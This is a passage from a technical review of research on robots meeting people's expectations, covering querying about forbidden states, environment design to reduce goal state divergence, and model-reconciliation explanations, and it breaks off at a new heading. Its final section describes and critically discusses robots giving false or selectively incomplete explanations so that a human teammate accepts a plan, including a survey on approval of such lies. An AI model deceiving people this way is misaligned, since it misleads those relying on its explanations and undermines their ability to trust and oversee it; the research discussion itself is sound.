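$$\min \sum_i d_i \qquad \begin{aligned} x(s_i) - d_i &= 0 && \text{if } s_i \text{ might be forbidden} \\ x(s_i) + d_i &\geq \varepsilon && \text{if } s_i \text{ might be required} \end{aligned}$$

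The threshold $\varepsilon$ has to be a small positive number. The paper has 0 instead, but $x$ and $d$ can't be negative, so a robot that never visited the state would satisfy that constraint. The constraint for states that the person has confirmed has the same slip. With thresholds of 0, a robot could satisfy the program by avoiding everything on one list and ignoring the other.

If every $d$ is 0, the robot follows the policy without asking the person. Otherwise, it asks about every state where $d$ is positive. It uses the answers to turn some candidates into firm requirements and remove others, then solves the program again.

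This works well for the two switches, even when only presses earn rewards. In the mental model, the only optimal policy is to press the left switch, so the supervisor might require the safe state and might forbid the unsafe one. In the robot's model, pressing the right switch satisfies both possible expectations. The robot presses it without asking, earns no points, and does what the supervisor wanted. The theorem does not prevent this, because the robot uses the reward only to work out the expectations and then ignores it.

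The method can also protect states the person never thought about. If someone believes the robot can't reach the table, no policy in their mental model visits it, so the robot has to ask before climbing up. The tea robot had this safeguard only if someone had written "the table is clear" as a fluent.

The drawback is that the robot may also have to ask about unimportant things. Suppose the start and the goal are at opposite ends of a row of 11 squares on an 11×11 grid, and the person rewards only reaching the goal, as soon as possible. There is one shortest route, so its 11 squares might all be required and the other 110 might all be forbidden. If an obstacle that the person doesn't know about blocks a square in the middle of the row, the shortest detour misses that square and enters three others. The robot has to ask about all four squares before it can take the detour, though the person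 probably doesn't care about any of them.

The two kinds of expectation are also rather extreme. A policy that reaches the safe state only one time in a thousand still meets the expectation that it visits that state. If every action carries a tiny risk of entering a forbidden state, no policy can avoid that state completely. The general definition allows limits between these extremes, but the method doesn't use them.

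### Five kinds of grid

Sreedharan and Mechergui tested the method in five grid domains, with four sizes of each and five random versions of each size. The simulated person wanted the robot to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen squares, and had a slightly incorrect model of the grid. In Walkway, for example, they didn't know that the robot could use a moving walkway. In the others they were wrong about obstacles, doors, puddles or the paths through a maze. The results for the smallest and largest grids were:

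| Domain | Grid | Average questions | Average time (seconds) | Expectations broken by simplified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 4×4 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| | 11×11 | 14.25 | 138.6 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 4×4 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| | 11×11 | 11.75 | 134.5 | 6 |
| Four Rooms | 5×5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| | 12×12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1 |
| Puddle | 5×5 | 3 | 13.2 | 1.1 |
| | 11×11 | 2.4 | 132.5 | 1.3 |
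| Maze | 3×3 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 1 |
| | 9×9 | 7.5 | 35.3 | 1.4 |

The robot asked the most questions on grids with 121 squares, where it averaged 14.25, and it needed less than four minutes even on the largest grid. That is a good result for a problem with so many candidates. The averages are a little uncertain, because five runs can't produce an average of 14.25 questions. The average of five whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.2, so some problems may be missing or counted more than once.

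One rival method, minimax-regret querying, chooses questions about side effects to limit the worst possible loss. It solved none of the problems within 30 minutes, because the number of policies it had to compute grows exponentially. Sreedharan and Mechergui ran it with every feature of the grid marked as unknown, which seems to be about the hardest setting for it. Its failure is fair evidence that it can't handle problems posed this way, but doesn't show how good its questions would be on a problem it could finish. Sreedharan and Mechergui also take the result as a sign that this whole group of methods needs a lot of computation, which is a lot to conclude from one method.

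The comparison with inverse reward design is harder to defend. Sreedharan and Mechergui left out the step that infers a distribution over true rewards. Instead, they gave the program their own lists of candidates, with a high reward for every state that might be required and a negative one for every state that might be forbidden. This saved a lot of computation and gave the program information about the mental model that the original method doesn't need. But it also removed the robot's estimate of which rewards were uncertain, which is what makes inverse reward design cautious.

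The replacement reward is a simplification that may itself cause some of the violations. Every policy visits the starting square, so that square is always on the list of states that might be required. A robot that earns a high reward for every step it spends there might do best by staying put, which would violate the expectation that it reach the goal.

The rival also couldn't ask questions, while Sreedharan and Mechergui's robot could ask as many as it needed and always got a correct answer. They justify this by saying inverse reward design doesn't support querying. The original paper didn't include questions, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be "key to addressing misspecified objectives". *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes questions about uncertain states as part of the method. A fairer test would let both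 robots ask the same number of questions, or none.

The table supports the conclusion that a robot shouldn't treat everything a person might want as something they do want. But the design of Sreedharan and Mechergui's method guarantees that it never breaks an expectation, as long as the mental model and the answers are correct, so the experiments couldn't really have contradicted that claim.

### People who predict badly

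The definition of human-sufficiency allows any planning function, which is one of the framework's strengths. Two people with the same mental model can accept different rewards because one predicts the robot's choices better. In the experiments, though, the simulated person always predicts the optimal policies for their own mental model. Their expectations are wrong only because that model is wrong, so the experiments test a knowledge gap but not the inferential gap.

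An appendix extends the method to people who plan imperfectly. It uses the noisy-rational model, in which the probability that a person picks a policy is

$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta V^{\pi}(s_0)}$$

$V^{\pi}(s_0)$ is the policy's value from the starting state. Suppose the supervisor offers 10 points for the safe state, so in their mental model pressing the left switch is worth 10 and pressing the right one is worth 0. They would pick the right switch about once in 22,000 times with $\beta = 1$, and 27% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

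The robot then considers every policy above some chosen probability, without knowing which one the person had in mind. It lists a state as possibly required if *any* of these policies visits it, and as possibly forbidden if any avoids it. The linear programs change only slightly, but the lists grow and can overlap. With a threshold of 20% and $\beta = 0.1$, both end states are on both lists. The robot can't both visit and avoid the safe state, so it has to ask about something the supervisor would consider obvious. On a large grid with many nearly optimal routes, it might have to ask about most of the squares.

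The noisy-rational model also represents a particular kind of bad reasoning, in which people mostly choose well and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The owner who locked the back door and still pictured the washing outside made a different kind of mistake. A noisy planner might pick the policy of trying the door, but would still correctly predict that the washing ends up wet. No value of $\beta$ can represent a person who expects that policy to end with dry washing and a jumper that fits.

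## The greenhouse fire and changes to the surroundings

The robots in the last three examples worked out what the person expected, and often had to ask. Someone in charge of a robot's workplace can also prevent some bad outcomes by moving, covering or removing things before anyone gives an instruction. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, propose a way to calculate which changes to make.

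In an example from Sikes and colleagues, a person asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps. The person expects it to use a watering pail and doesn't know it can use a hose. The hose is nearby, so the robot grabs it and sprays water everywhere. The hot lamps shatter from the sudden change in temperature, sparks fall on the plants, and the greenhouse catches fire. To prevent this, they suggest moving the pail closer to the robot, moving the hose out of reach, or covering the lamps.

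Earlier researchers had used this approach, called environment design, for other purposes, often to make an agent's goal easier to recognize. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) continues that work by arranging a workspace so that a robot can infer a person's goal even when the person's control inputs are noisy. The roles are reversed in the greenhouse, where the person has to predict the robot.

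### Counting the differences

Goal state divergence is the set of fluents that are true in one final state and false in the other. If $s^H$ is the expected state and $s^R$ is the state the robot actually reaches, then

$$\mathrm{GSD} = (s^H \setminus s^R) \cup (s^R \setminus s^H)$$

Five fluents are enough to describe the greenhouse example. In the expected state, "plants watered" and "pail used" are true. In the actual state, "plants watered", "hose used", "lamps broken" and "fire" are true. Only "plants watered" has the same value in both states, so the divergence consists of the other four fluents.

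The score of 4 doesn't measure how bad the outcome was. A robot that used the hose safely but left two doors open would also score 4, and an unexpected improvement counts as much as unexpected damage. Sikes (2025) develops the method further in a master's thesis, *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, and suggests that future work should separate harmless differences from dangerous ones.

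The tea robot tried to find out which parts of the expected state its user needed. Here the aim is to match the whole expected state, including any parts the person doesn't care about.

### The largest and smallest possible divergence

To calculate the divergence exactly, one has to know which plan the person has in mind. Even a designer with a perfect copy of the mental model may not know this, because several plans may work in it. Sikes and colleagues therefore calculate the largest and smallest divergence possible:

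$$\mathrm{GD}^{\uparrow} = \max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R} \lvert \mathrm{GSD} \rvert \qquad \mathrm{GD}^{\downarrow} = \min_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R} \lvert \mathrm{GSD} \rvert$$

Here $\pi^H$ can be any plan that works in the mental model, and $\pi^R$ any plan that works in the robot's model. The true divergence must lie between the two bounds. In the greenhouse, the bounds are 4 and 0 because the robot could use the hose or the pail.

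(The thesis also gives $\mathrm{GD}^{\uparrow} - \mathrm{GD}^{\downarrow}$ as an approximation of the divergence. This difference measures only how uncertain the estimate is. If both bounds were 4, the divergence would be exactly 4, but the difference would be 0.)

The bounds can be loose because they include plans that nobody would expect and the robot would never choose. For example, moving the hose doesn't lower the upper bound, because the robot could still go and get it wherever you put it. In an appendix, Sikes tightens the bounds by counting only optimal plans for the robot and, for the person, only plans they are reasonably likely to expect according to the noisy-rational model. Since that model assigns higher probability to lower-cost plans, this amounts to ignoring every plan above a certain cost.

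Suppose that using the hose takes one step and using the pail takes two, that the spray always breaks uncovered lamps, and that moving the tools makes the pail the cheaper choice. If both sides consider only their cheapest plans, the bounds are as follows:

| Change | Tool the robot uses | Actual divergence | Bounds over all plans | Bounds over cheapest plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hose | 4 | 0 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
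| Move pail closer and hose further away | Pail | 0 | 0 and 4 | 0 and 0 |
| Cover the lamps | Hose | 2 | 0 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Remove the hose | Pail | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The tighter bounds show that moving the tools is enough. Under the looser bounds, the designer has to remove the hose, but the guarantee is stronger. If someone leaves the pail at the far end of the greenhouse one evening, the hose becomes the easiest option again, and a designer who only moved the tools will have a fire. Sikes accepts that moving the tools would make the fire unlikely without ruling it out.

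In most real places, though, no change to the surroundings could bring the looser upper bound down to zero. If we add a sixth fluent, "the pail is on its shelf", both models contain a plan that puts the pail back after watering and another that leaves it out. The person might expect one and the robot might follow the other, so the upper bound is at least 1 even if the person knows everything about the robot.

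### Making a planning program do the work

Sikes and colleagues turn the calculation of each bound into a single planning problem, which they can give to an ordinary planning program. The new problem contains two copies of every fluent, one for what happens in the mental model and one for what happens in the robot's. The program has to do three things in order:

1. Find a plan that achieves the goal in the mental model.
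2. Find a plan that achieves the goal in the robot's model.
3. Compare the two final states one fluent at a time, using special actions that have their own costs.

For the upper bound, comparing two fluents that disagree has zero cost, while comparing two that agree costs more than $2^{2n}$, where $n$ is the number of fluents. That is more than the program could save by choosing shorter plans, so the lowest-cost solution contains two plans whose outcomes disagree as much as possible. The number of disagreements is the upper bound. The lower bound uses the same method with the two costs swapped.

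With five fluents, $2^{2n}$ is 1,024, so each agreement could add 1,025 to the total, while each step adds 1. If the person expects the pail and the robot uses the hose, the two plans together take three steps and agree only about the plants, for a total of 1,028. If both use the pail, the plans take four steps and agree on all five fluents, for a total of 5,129. The program chooses the first pair because its total is lower, and finds four disagreements.

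If the person expects only optimal plans, changing the costs in the planning problem is enough to calculate the tighter bounds. Each step of the person's plan must cost more than any plan the robot could need, and each step of the robot's plan must cost more than all the comparisons together. The program then minimises the cost of the person's plan first and the robot's plan second, and uses the comparisons only to choose between plans of equal cost. If the person might also expect plans with somewhat higher costs, the planning problem needs extra constraints to keep the person's plan under the cost limit.

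### Finding the cheapest changes

The designer also has a list $U$ of possible changes, each with a cost, and has to solve

$$\min_{\xi \subseteq U} C(\xi) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{GD}^{\downarrow} \leq \ell \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{GD}^{\uparrow} \leq k$$

$C(\xi)$ is the total cost of the chosen changes, and both bounds are calculated after the changes are made. The limits $\ell$ and $k$ are the most divergence the designer will accept in the best and worst cases.

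The main algorithm covers the case where $\ell$ is 0, all changes are weighted equally, and each change makes one fluent true or false in the starting situation. It first looks for a single change that would allow the person's plan and the robot's plan to end in the same state. The planning program can find the change and both plans together because the change is an extra action at the beginning. The algorithm then checks the upper bound. If the bound is too high, it rules out that change and looks for another. After single changes, it tries pairs, then sets of three, and so on, so the first set that passes is one of the smallest that can.

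In the greenhouse with $k = 0$, removing the hose is enough. Covering the lamps would prevent the fire but fail the test, because the person still expects the pail. Covering the lamps would pass if $k$ were raised to 2. But if the person had expected the hose, a fire that broke the lamps would also pass, since "lamps broken" and "fire" are only two differences. A designer who cares mainly about fires therefore can't express that through the choice of $k$.

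The formula also leaves out what the robot loses when a change is made. Without the hose, every watering takes two steps instead of one, and the robot no longer has its best tool for putting out a fire that starts some other way. An ordinary list of drawbacks could include a guess at these losses, but Sikes and colleagues don't calculate them.

### Tests with the answer built in

Sikes and colleagues took five problems from each of five planning-competition domains. They used each original problem as the robot's model and made the mental model by deleting five random facts from the starting situation. They did this five times per problem, which gave 125 pairs of models. They required the algorithm to bring both bounds down to zero and compared it with an exhaustive search that tried one set of changes after another.

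Averaging the reported times over the five problems in each domain gives:

| Domain | Fluents | Algorithm (seconds) | Exhaustive search (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 71–89 | 95 | 415 |
| Depot | 58–94 | 76 | 396 |
| Elevator | 38–81 | 4 | 19 |
| Logistics | 62 | 32 | 49 |
| Zenotravel | 67–95 | 7 | 30 |

The algorithm was four to five times as fast in every domain except Logistics, where checking the upper bound took most of the time. The number of fluents doesn't explain much of the variation in running time. An Elevator problem with 81 fluents took about four seconds, while a Blocksworld problem with 71 took more than a minute.

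The 2024 paper reports only the times as results, because Sikes and colleagues had made sure that a solution existed. Five changes were always enough to undo the five deletions. Sikes and colleagues also rewrote the goals so that all plans would lead to the same final state. This made an upper bound of zero possible, but it also ruled out the problem in the greenhouse, where one goal allowed two very different outcomes.

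The running times also suggest that the designer had only five possible changes to choose from, and that every problem needed all of them. Five changes have $2^5 = 32$ subsets. In the smallest Elevator problem, calculating the lower bound took 0.543 seconds and the upper bound 0.561. Calculating the lower bound 32 times and the upper bound once would take 17.9 seconds, which is how long the exhaustive search took. The same calculation comes close for most of the other problems. A real greenhouse might offer twenty changes, which have over a million subsets. The algorithm should have a bigger advantage over exhaustive search there, but these tests can't show how long the algorithm would take.

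It is also doubtful whether the five changes were changes to the surroundings. The algorithm can alter the starting situation in either model, and the mental models were missing facts that were true in the robot's model. Putting those facts back makes the models match without moving anything, which in practice would mean telling the person something. Removing the facts from the robot's world would also make the models match, but it might take away a truck the robot needs for its deliveries.

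The thesis adds a more informative experiment, though only in the Elevator domain. Sikes both added and removed facts at random, without guaranteeing that a perfect solution existed, and allowed between one and five changes. Both bounds fell as the number of changes increased, and they reached zero in one problem. *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, reports that the method effectively reduced divergence in tests on several planning benchmarks. In the 125 original tests, any correct algorithm with enough time would have reduced divergence to zero.

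### A safe greenhouse and a false belief

The method's main advantage is that it requires nothing of the person during the task, because the designer makes the changes before the person or the robot starts work. In an earlier proposal by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), people judged the robot's plans and reshaped the environment themselves, which Sikes and colleagues consider too much work. A robot that knew the person's mental model could also choose the pail on its own, as robots that make explicable plans do. But it would have to carry out the longer plan every time, while the designer only has to make the change once. And sometimes no plan works in both the robot's model and the person's, so the robot can't do what the person expects.

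The method depends on knowing the person's mental model of the robot in advance. Sikes argues that this is realistic in some structured workplaces. A greenhouse worker who has spent years with an older robot that couldn't use hoses will probably expect the same of its replacement, and so will their colleagues. The designer could then use one mental model for many tasks and several people. The method looks much less practical in a private kitchen, where the contents of the cupboards and the people giving instructions change every day.

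The looser bounds also offer some protection against poor reasoning. They allow the person to expect any plan that works in the mental model, however roundabout, so an upper bound of zero holds for careless planners as well as careful ones. It doesn't hold for the owner who locked the back door and still expected the washing to be dried outside, because that plan fails even in the owner's own mental model. That model matches the robot's, and the only plan that works in either is to use the dryer. Both bounds are therefore zero before the designer has changed anything, even though the robot still shrinks the jumper.

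The greenhouse worker's false belief also persists. After the designer removes the hose, the robot waters the plants with the pail every day, as the worker expects, so the worker has no reason to suspect that it can do anything else. If a contractor leaves a hose behind one afternoon, the worker will give the usual instruction without moving the hose first.

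## The crouching robot and explanation by correcting the person's model

A robot could correct a false belief like the greenhouse worker's by telling the worker about the hose. But its model and the person's may differ in dozens of ways, and few people want to hear about all of them. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) shows how a robot could choose which differences to mention.

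Their example is the Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm and a torso that moves up and down. It has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over, but its user doesn't know this. To move a block, the robot picks it up, tucks in its arm, drives to the destination and puts the block down. To the user, tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step.

### Two descriptions of driving

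The robot and the user have different versions of two actions:

| Action | Robot's model | Mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Drive from A to B | Requires: robot at A, arm tucked, torso lowered. Result: robot at B and no longer at A | Requires: robot at A. Result: robot at B and no longer at A |
| Tuck the arm | Result: arm tucked, torso lowered | Result: arm tucked |
| Lower the torso | Result: torso lowered | Result: torso lowered |

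In the robot's model, tucking the arm also lowers the torso so the arm can rest on the base. The shortest plan therefore has four steps. In the person's mental model, three steps are enough because the robot can drive off as soon as it has picked up the block.

The models differ in three places, so there are three corrections the robot could make:

- **Arm:** driving requires a tucked arm.
- **Torso:** driving requires a lowered torso.
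- **Tucking:** tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

Model reconciliation means correcting the mental model until the robot's plan is optimal in it. Each correction has to agree with the robot's model, and the robot looks for the smallest set that works:

$$\min_{\mathcal{E}} \lvert \mathcal{E} \rvert \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of corrections, $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$ is the person's mental model after they accept the corrections, and $\pi^*$ is the robot's plan. $C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}$ is the lowest cost of any plan in the corrected model.

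Showing that the plan is possible wouldn't be enough, because the user never doubted that the four steps would move the block and only wondered why the robot didn't leave one out. Chakraborti and colleagues cite psychological research that found explanations usually compare what happened with an alternative.

Three possible corrections give $2^3 = 8$ possible models:

| Corrections made | Cheapest way to get the block moved | Steps | Is the robot's plan optimal? |
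|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pick up, drive, put down | 3 | No, it has an extra step |
| Arm | Pick up, tuck, drive, put down | 4 | Yes |
| Torso | Pick up, lower torso, drive, put down | 4 | No, the torso is still up |
| Tucking | Pick up, drive, put down | 3 | No, it has an extra step |
| Arm, torso | Pick up, tuck, lower torso, drive, put down | 5 | No, the torso is still up |
| Arm, tucking | Pick up, tuck, drive, put down | 4 | Yes |
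| Torso, tucking | Pick up, tuck *or* lower torso, drive, put down | 4 | Yes, tied with another plan |
| All three | Pick up, tuck, drive, put down | 4 | Yes |

The arm correction is the only one that explains the plan by itself, so it is the minimal explanation. Once the user knows that the robot must tuck its arm to drive, they see no wasted steps in the plan.

### When another true fact spoils the explanation

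Suppose the user later reads in the manual that the torso also has to be down before the robot drives. They still don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so they expect the robot to tuck the arm and lower the torso as separate steps. The plan that made sense to them before now seems to be missing a step, even though everything they have learned is true.

Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of explanation, called monotonic, after which the plan stays optimal whichever of the remaining corrections the person hears about. Their example is the torso and tucking corrections together. In the table, the plan stays optimal when the arm correction is added to these two. The arm and tucking corrections together also form a monotonic explanation, and Chakraborti and colleagues note that there can be several shortest monotonic explanations.

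The choice between them could matter a lot to someone who steers the robot. After the torso and tucking corrections, the user believes that the robot only needs a lowered torso. They accept the robot's plan because no shorter plan exists, but they may well lower the torso themselves and try to drive off with the arm sticking out. A user who has heard only the arm correction will tuck the arm, which also lowers the torso. The minimal explanation is easier to overturn, but it teaches this user to drive safely. Both definitions require only that one plan look optimal, and a person can accept that plan without being able to predict the next one.

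### Searching through models

To compare models, the program writes each one as a list of statements, such as "driving requires a tucked arm" or "the block starts at A". A correction adds or deletes one statement. To find a minimal explanation, the program starts from the mental model and tries single corrections, then pairs, then sets of three, and so on, until the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. It has to solve a planning problem for every model it tries, so it first tries corrections that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person expects.

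The search for a monotonic explanation starts from the robot's model and removes as many corrections as it can without spoiling the plan. The corrections that remain are the explanation. For the Fetch, the program can leave out the arm correction or the torso correction, but not both, and it can't leave out the tucking correction. If leaving out one set of corrections spoils the plan, the program doesn't have to test any larger set that contains it.

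Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on four problems in each of three planning domains. They made the mental models by deleting random preconditions and effects.

| Domain | Total differences | Minimal explanation | Monotonic explanation | Seconds to find minimal | Seconds to find monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 10 | 2–3 corrections | 3–5 | 12–127 | 305–1,101 |
| Rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 13–105 | 2,018–3,801 |
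| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 71–100 | 9–14 |

In the Rover problems, the robot could leave out at least eight of the ten differences. A cruder method, which lists every difference that concerns an action in the plan, gave nine or ten corrections there. This method can also miss an important correction, because a false belief about an action the robot doesn't use may make another plan look better. In Logistics, the person needed to hear nearly every difference, so choosing carefully left out at most one correction.

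The search time is a bigger problem. In another Blocksworld test, raising the number of differences from three to ten lengthened the search for one minimal explanation from 18 seconds to nearly two hours. Chakraborti and colleagues also tried replacing the check for optimality with quicker tests, such as whether every step of the plan contributes something. This barely changed the times in Blocksworld and Rover. In two Logistics problems the search was much faster, but it stopped after three corrections when the person needed five.

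No people took part in these tests, but later experiments examined how real people respond to corrections. The method assumes that the robot has a copy of the person's mental model, and that the person accepts every correction and then plans as well as the robot does.

### Doing what the person expects

A robot can sometimes avoid explaining itself by following an explicable plan. Such a plan has to work in the robot's model, and its cost in the mental model has to be close to that of the cheapest plan there:

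$$C(\pi, \mathcal{M}^R_h) \approx C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R_h}$$

This makes extra work for the robot. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) gives the example of a Mars rover that, once in position, needs a single action to take a picture. A Martian watching the rover expects six actions, because it believes the rover must first collect and report soil and rock samples. The rover can perform all six to match that expectation, or it can explain itself, which takes up to six corrections to the Martian's model, depending on the task.

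Sometimes no plan matches the person's expectations. Every plan that works for the Fetch includes tucking the arm, so the robot can't carry out the three-step plan its user has in mind.

Plans with similar costs can also have different outcomes. Suppose the owner of the washing robot thinks hanging the washing outside takes two steps, the same as using the dryer. Both plans are then optimal in the owner's mental model, so the dryer plan counts as perfectly explicable, even if the owner expects the robot to hang the washing outside.

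The robot can also combine the two approaches. It chooses a plan $\pi$ and a set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$ together, to minimise

$$\lvert \mathcal{E} \rvert + \alpha \left( C(\pi, \mathcal{M}^R) - C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R} \right)$$

The plan has to work in the robot's model and be optimal in the person's model after the corrections. The expression in brackets is the plan's extra cost over the robot's lowest-cost plan, and each unit of extra cost counts as much as $\alpha$ corrections. At $\alpha = 0$, the robot explains as little as it can, whatever the plan costs. If $\alpha$ is high enough, the robot always follows its lowest-cost plan and explains as much as necessary.

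For example, a robot has to photograph a room in a damaged building, and its commander has a map from before the disaster. The route the commander expects is blocked. The robot's easiest route goes through gaps where walls have collapsed, and explaining it takes three corrections to the map: two new openings and one blocked path. If the robot instead cleared the rubble from a corridor already on the map, it would only have to mention the blocked path.

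Chakraborti and colleagues don't give the cost of clearing the rubble, so suppose it adds 4 units. The plan that clears the rubble then scores $1 + 4\alpha$ and the lowest-cost route scores 3, so the robot clears the rubble whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.5. Even at $\alpha = 0$, the robot must explain one thing, because it can't take the route the commander expects.

On the maps that Chakraborti and colleagues prepared for a small study, the robot's lowest-cost plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections. Mixed plans had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Plans that matched the old map had an average cost of 16 and needed no corrections. These averages come from partly different sets of maps, so the comparison is rough, but avoiding explanation altogether clearly led to plans with a much higher cost.

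The search is slow here too. It took more than an hour and a half on one problem about a cocktail-making robot, with ten differences between the models. But the robot needs to run the search only once per problem, because it can reuse the results for any $\alpha$. A designer still has to pick $\alpha$, and the formula counts only the burden on the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues accept that it should also count the effort a person makes to understand the plan and the corrections.

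### Explaining without knowing what the person believes

In *On Model Reconciliation*, Ho and Tran (2022) dropped the assumption that the robot has a copy of the person's mental model. Their robot presents its plan and uses the person's objections to find out what that person believes.

In their example, block A sits on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. The robot's plan is to lift A off B, put A on the table, pick up B and put it on A. The person believes the robot can place a block without holding it, so they reply that one step, placing B on A, is enough. The robot points out that it has to be holding B. The person then suggests picking up B and placing it on A, because they also believe the robot can pick up a block that has another one on top. After the robot corrects this too, the person finds no plan shorter than four steps and accepts the robot's plan.

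The person still wrongly thinks the robot can lift one block off another when the first isn't resting on the second. That belief doesn't produce a shorter plan for this problem, so the robot has no way of discovering it. Ho and Tran show that it would come up in a different arrangement of blocks. Until the robot faces such an arrangement, it and the person may both think they understand each other.

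In general, the person can accept the plan, reject a correction that their model already includes, say which step seems impossible and why, or propose a shorter plan. The robot tries small explanations before large ones. Ho and Tran assume that both sides are truthful and use the same fluents, and that no messages are lost.

They tested this on 12 planning problems with six kinds of difference between the models, using a second program to play the person. The two programs agreed within seven rounds every time, and Ho and Tran report that the explanations matched those of earlier systems that had the mental model. Explanations could still be long when there were few rounds. In one Rover problem, where the simulated person was missing whole actions, the robot made 41 corrections in three rounds. A program can take in that many corrections at once, but a person probably couldn't. Few people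 could identify the exact precondition that fails at step 3 of a plan, either.

### When the person is right

All these methods move the person's beliefs towards the robot's model. If that model is wrong, a successful explanation gives the person the same false belief. A washing robot with a faulty sensor might wrongly tell its owner that the back door is locked, and an owner who trusts the robot would accept an unnecessary trip to the dryer.

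Chakraborti and colleagues mention in their original paper that the person could respond by correcting the robot, but they don't develop the idea. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that allows this. A conversation starts when the person interrupts or does something the robot didn't expect. The system uses a language model to work out from what the person says whether the robot or the person is missing a fact. The robot then either updates its own model or tells the person the missing fact and asks them to repeat it.

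Moorman and colleagues propose to test this by having people organise a dinner party with a robot. The person and the robot would each start with correct but incomplete facts, and the researchers would treat the combined facts as the truth. This would show whether the two can pool their knowledge. It wouldn't show what happens when the person says the door is open and the robot says it's locked, which is the case the objection is about.

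*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) addresses some disagreements of this kind, using a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. The user can ask why the robot can't do something, such as pick up the "greenish cup". A language model matches the user's words to the names in the robot's models and looks for the cause. The robot may not know that kind of object, may not have detected one nearby, may lack the skill, or may be waiting for a precondition to be met. It doesn't need a full model of what the user believes, because it can infer the relevant belief from the question.

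A user who disagrees with the answer can say so. For example, if the user says "But the microwave is open!", the robot changes its record of the microwave. If the robot has missed an object, it may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, it accepts the user's claim that the object is there.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 short episodes, running each one three times:

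| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Explaining that an object is missing from the robot's model | 100% |
| Explaining an unmet precondition | 79% |
| Suggesting how to recover | 78% |

A model given the camera image but not the robot's own records did much worse on all three. Many of the mistakes about preconditions came from odd names. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes misidentified it as an IKEA bag. A short dictionary of such names raised accuracy on preconditions from 79% to 92%. These figures come from only 11 episodes, and one of the researchers and the same language model did the scoring, though their scores agreed closely. Besch and colleagues have not yet run a user study.

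The wheelchair robot does answer the objection for simple facts about the room, but partly by assuming that the user is right. That is sensible when the user is looking straight at the microwave. If a bad angle makes a closed door look open to them, the robot will record it as open. The robot also can't learn a new skill or a new kind of object this way, so it can only explain what it lacks.

### Explanations chosen to win acceptance

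A single constraint in the search requires corrections to agree with the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without it, the same program could find explanations that the robot has recorded as false. Some of these might be shorter than any true one.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, describe such a case in a building damaged by an earthquake. A rescuer asks a teammate why they are taking a roundabout route. An honest answer would have to list several piles of rubble. The teammate could instead falsely claim that one door is blocked, which would immediately make the route look sensible.

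Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people online what they thought of this and two other ways of manipulating a teammate. One group imagined misleading a human teammate, another judged a robot that misled a human, and the third imagined misleading a robot. Opinion was divided in all three groups, with few people in the middle. Opinions were almost the same whether a human or a robot misled the human teammate. People were more comfortable with misleading a robot, and about 60% approved of giving it the false explanation. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, approval of the lie fell unless the teammate was a robot.

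The survey is weak evidence that people would accept such lies from a real robot. The situation was imaginary, and respondents were told as fact that the lie would make the explanation more effective. Anyone deciding whether to let robots lie would want to know how often the robots would be wrong about that.

The participants also saw a true alternative, in which the teammate says that the left and right parts of the building don't connect in the upper half of the map. This explanation is short, although the teammate didn't reason that way when choosing the route. Only 15% of participants with a human teammate objected to it, and support was higher in the groups with robots. So, at least in this example, the teammate could avoid much of the effort of a full explanation without lying.

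The paper compares the robot with a doctor who keeps bad news from a patient. This practice once had strong support, and a text attributed to Hippocrates advises doctors to conceal most things. But support has declined a great deal among both doctors and patients. One reason for caution is that placebos depend on trust, which wears away once people know that doctors deceive them. Chakraborti and Kambhampati add that a patient expects to recover and become the doctor's equal again, which isn't how most people's dealings with machines work.

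The conference version, *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019), argues that this is a different problem from value alignment, because a robot that has no malice and understands what the team wants could still lie to serve the team's goal. But whether a lie serves the goal depends on what the goal includes. If the rescuer also wants honest answers, a robot that lies has satisfied the stated goal but failed the true one, like the robot that made tea from the poor leaves.

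Keeping the constraint rules out false corrections, but a robot can still mislead someone by giving only some of the true ones. The Fetch user who hears about the torso but not the arm may tip the robot over. Chakraborti and colleagues defend leaving things out on the grounds that doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors, and schools teach Newton before Einstein. That is reasonable if the omitted details don't affect what the person will do. But the search has no information about what the person will do, and finds only the fewest corrections that make the plan acceptable.

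### An accepted plan and a shrunken jumper

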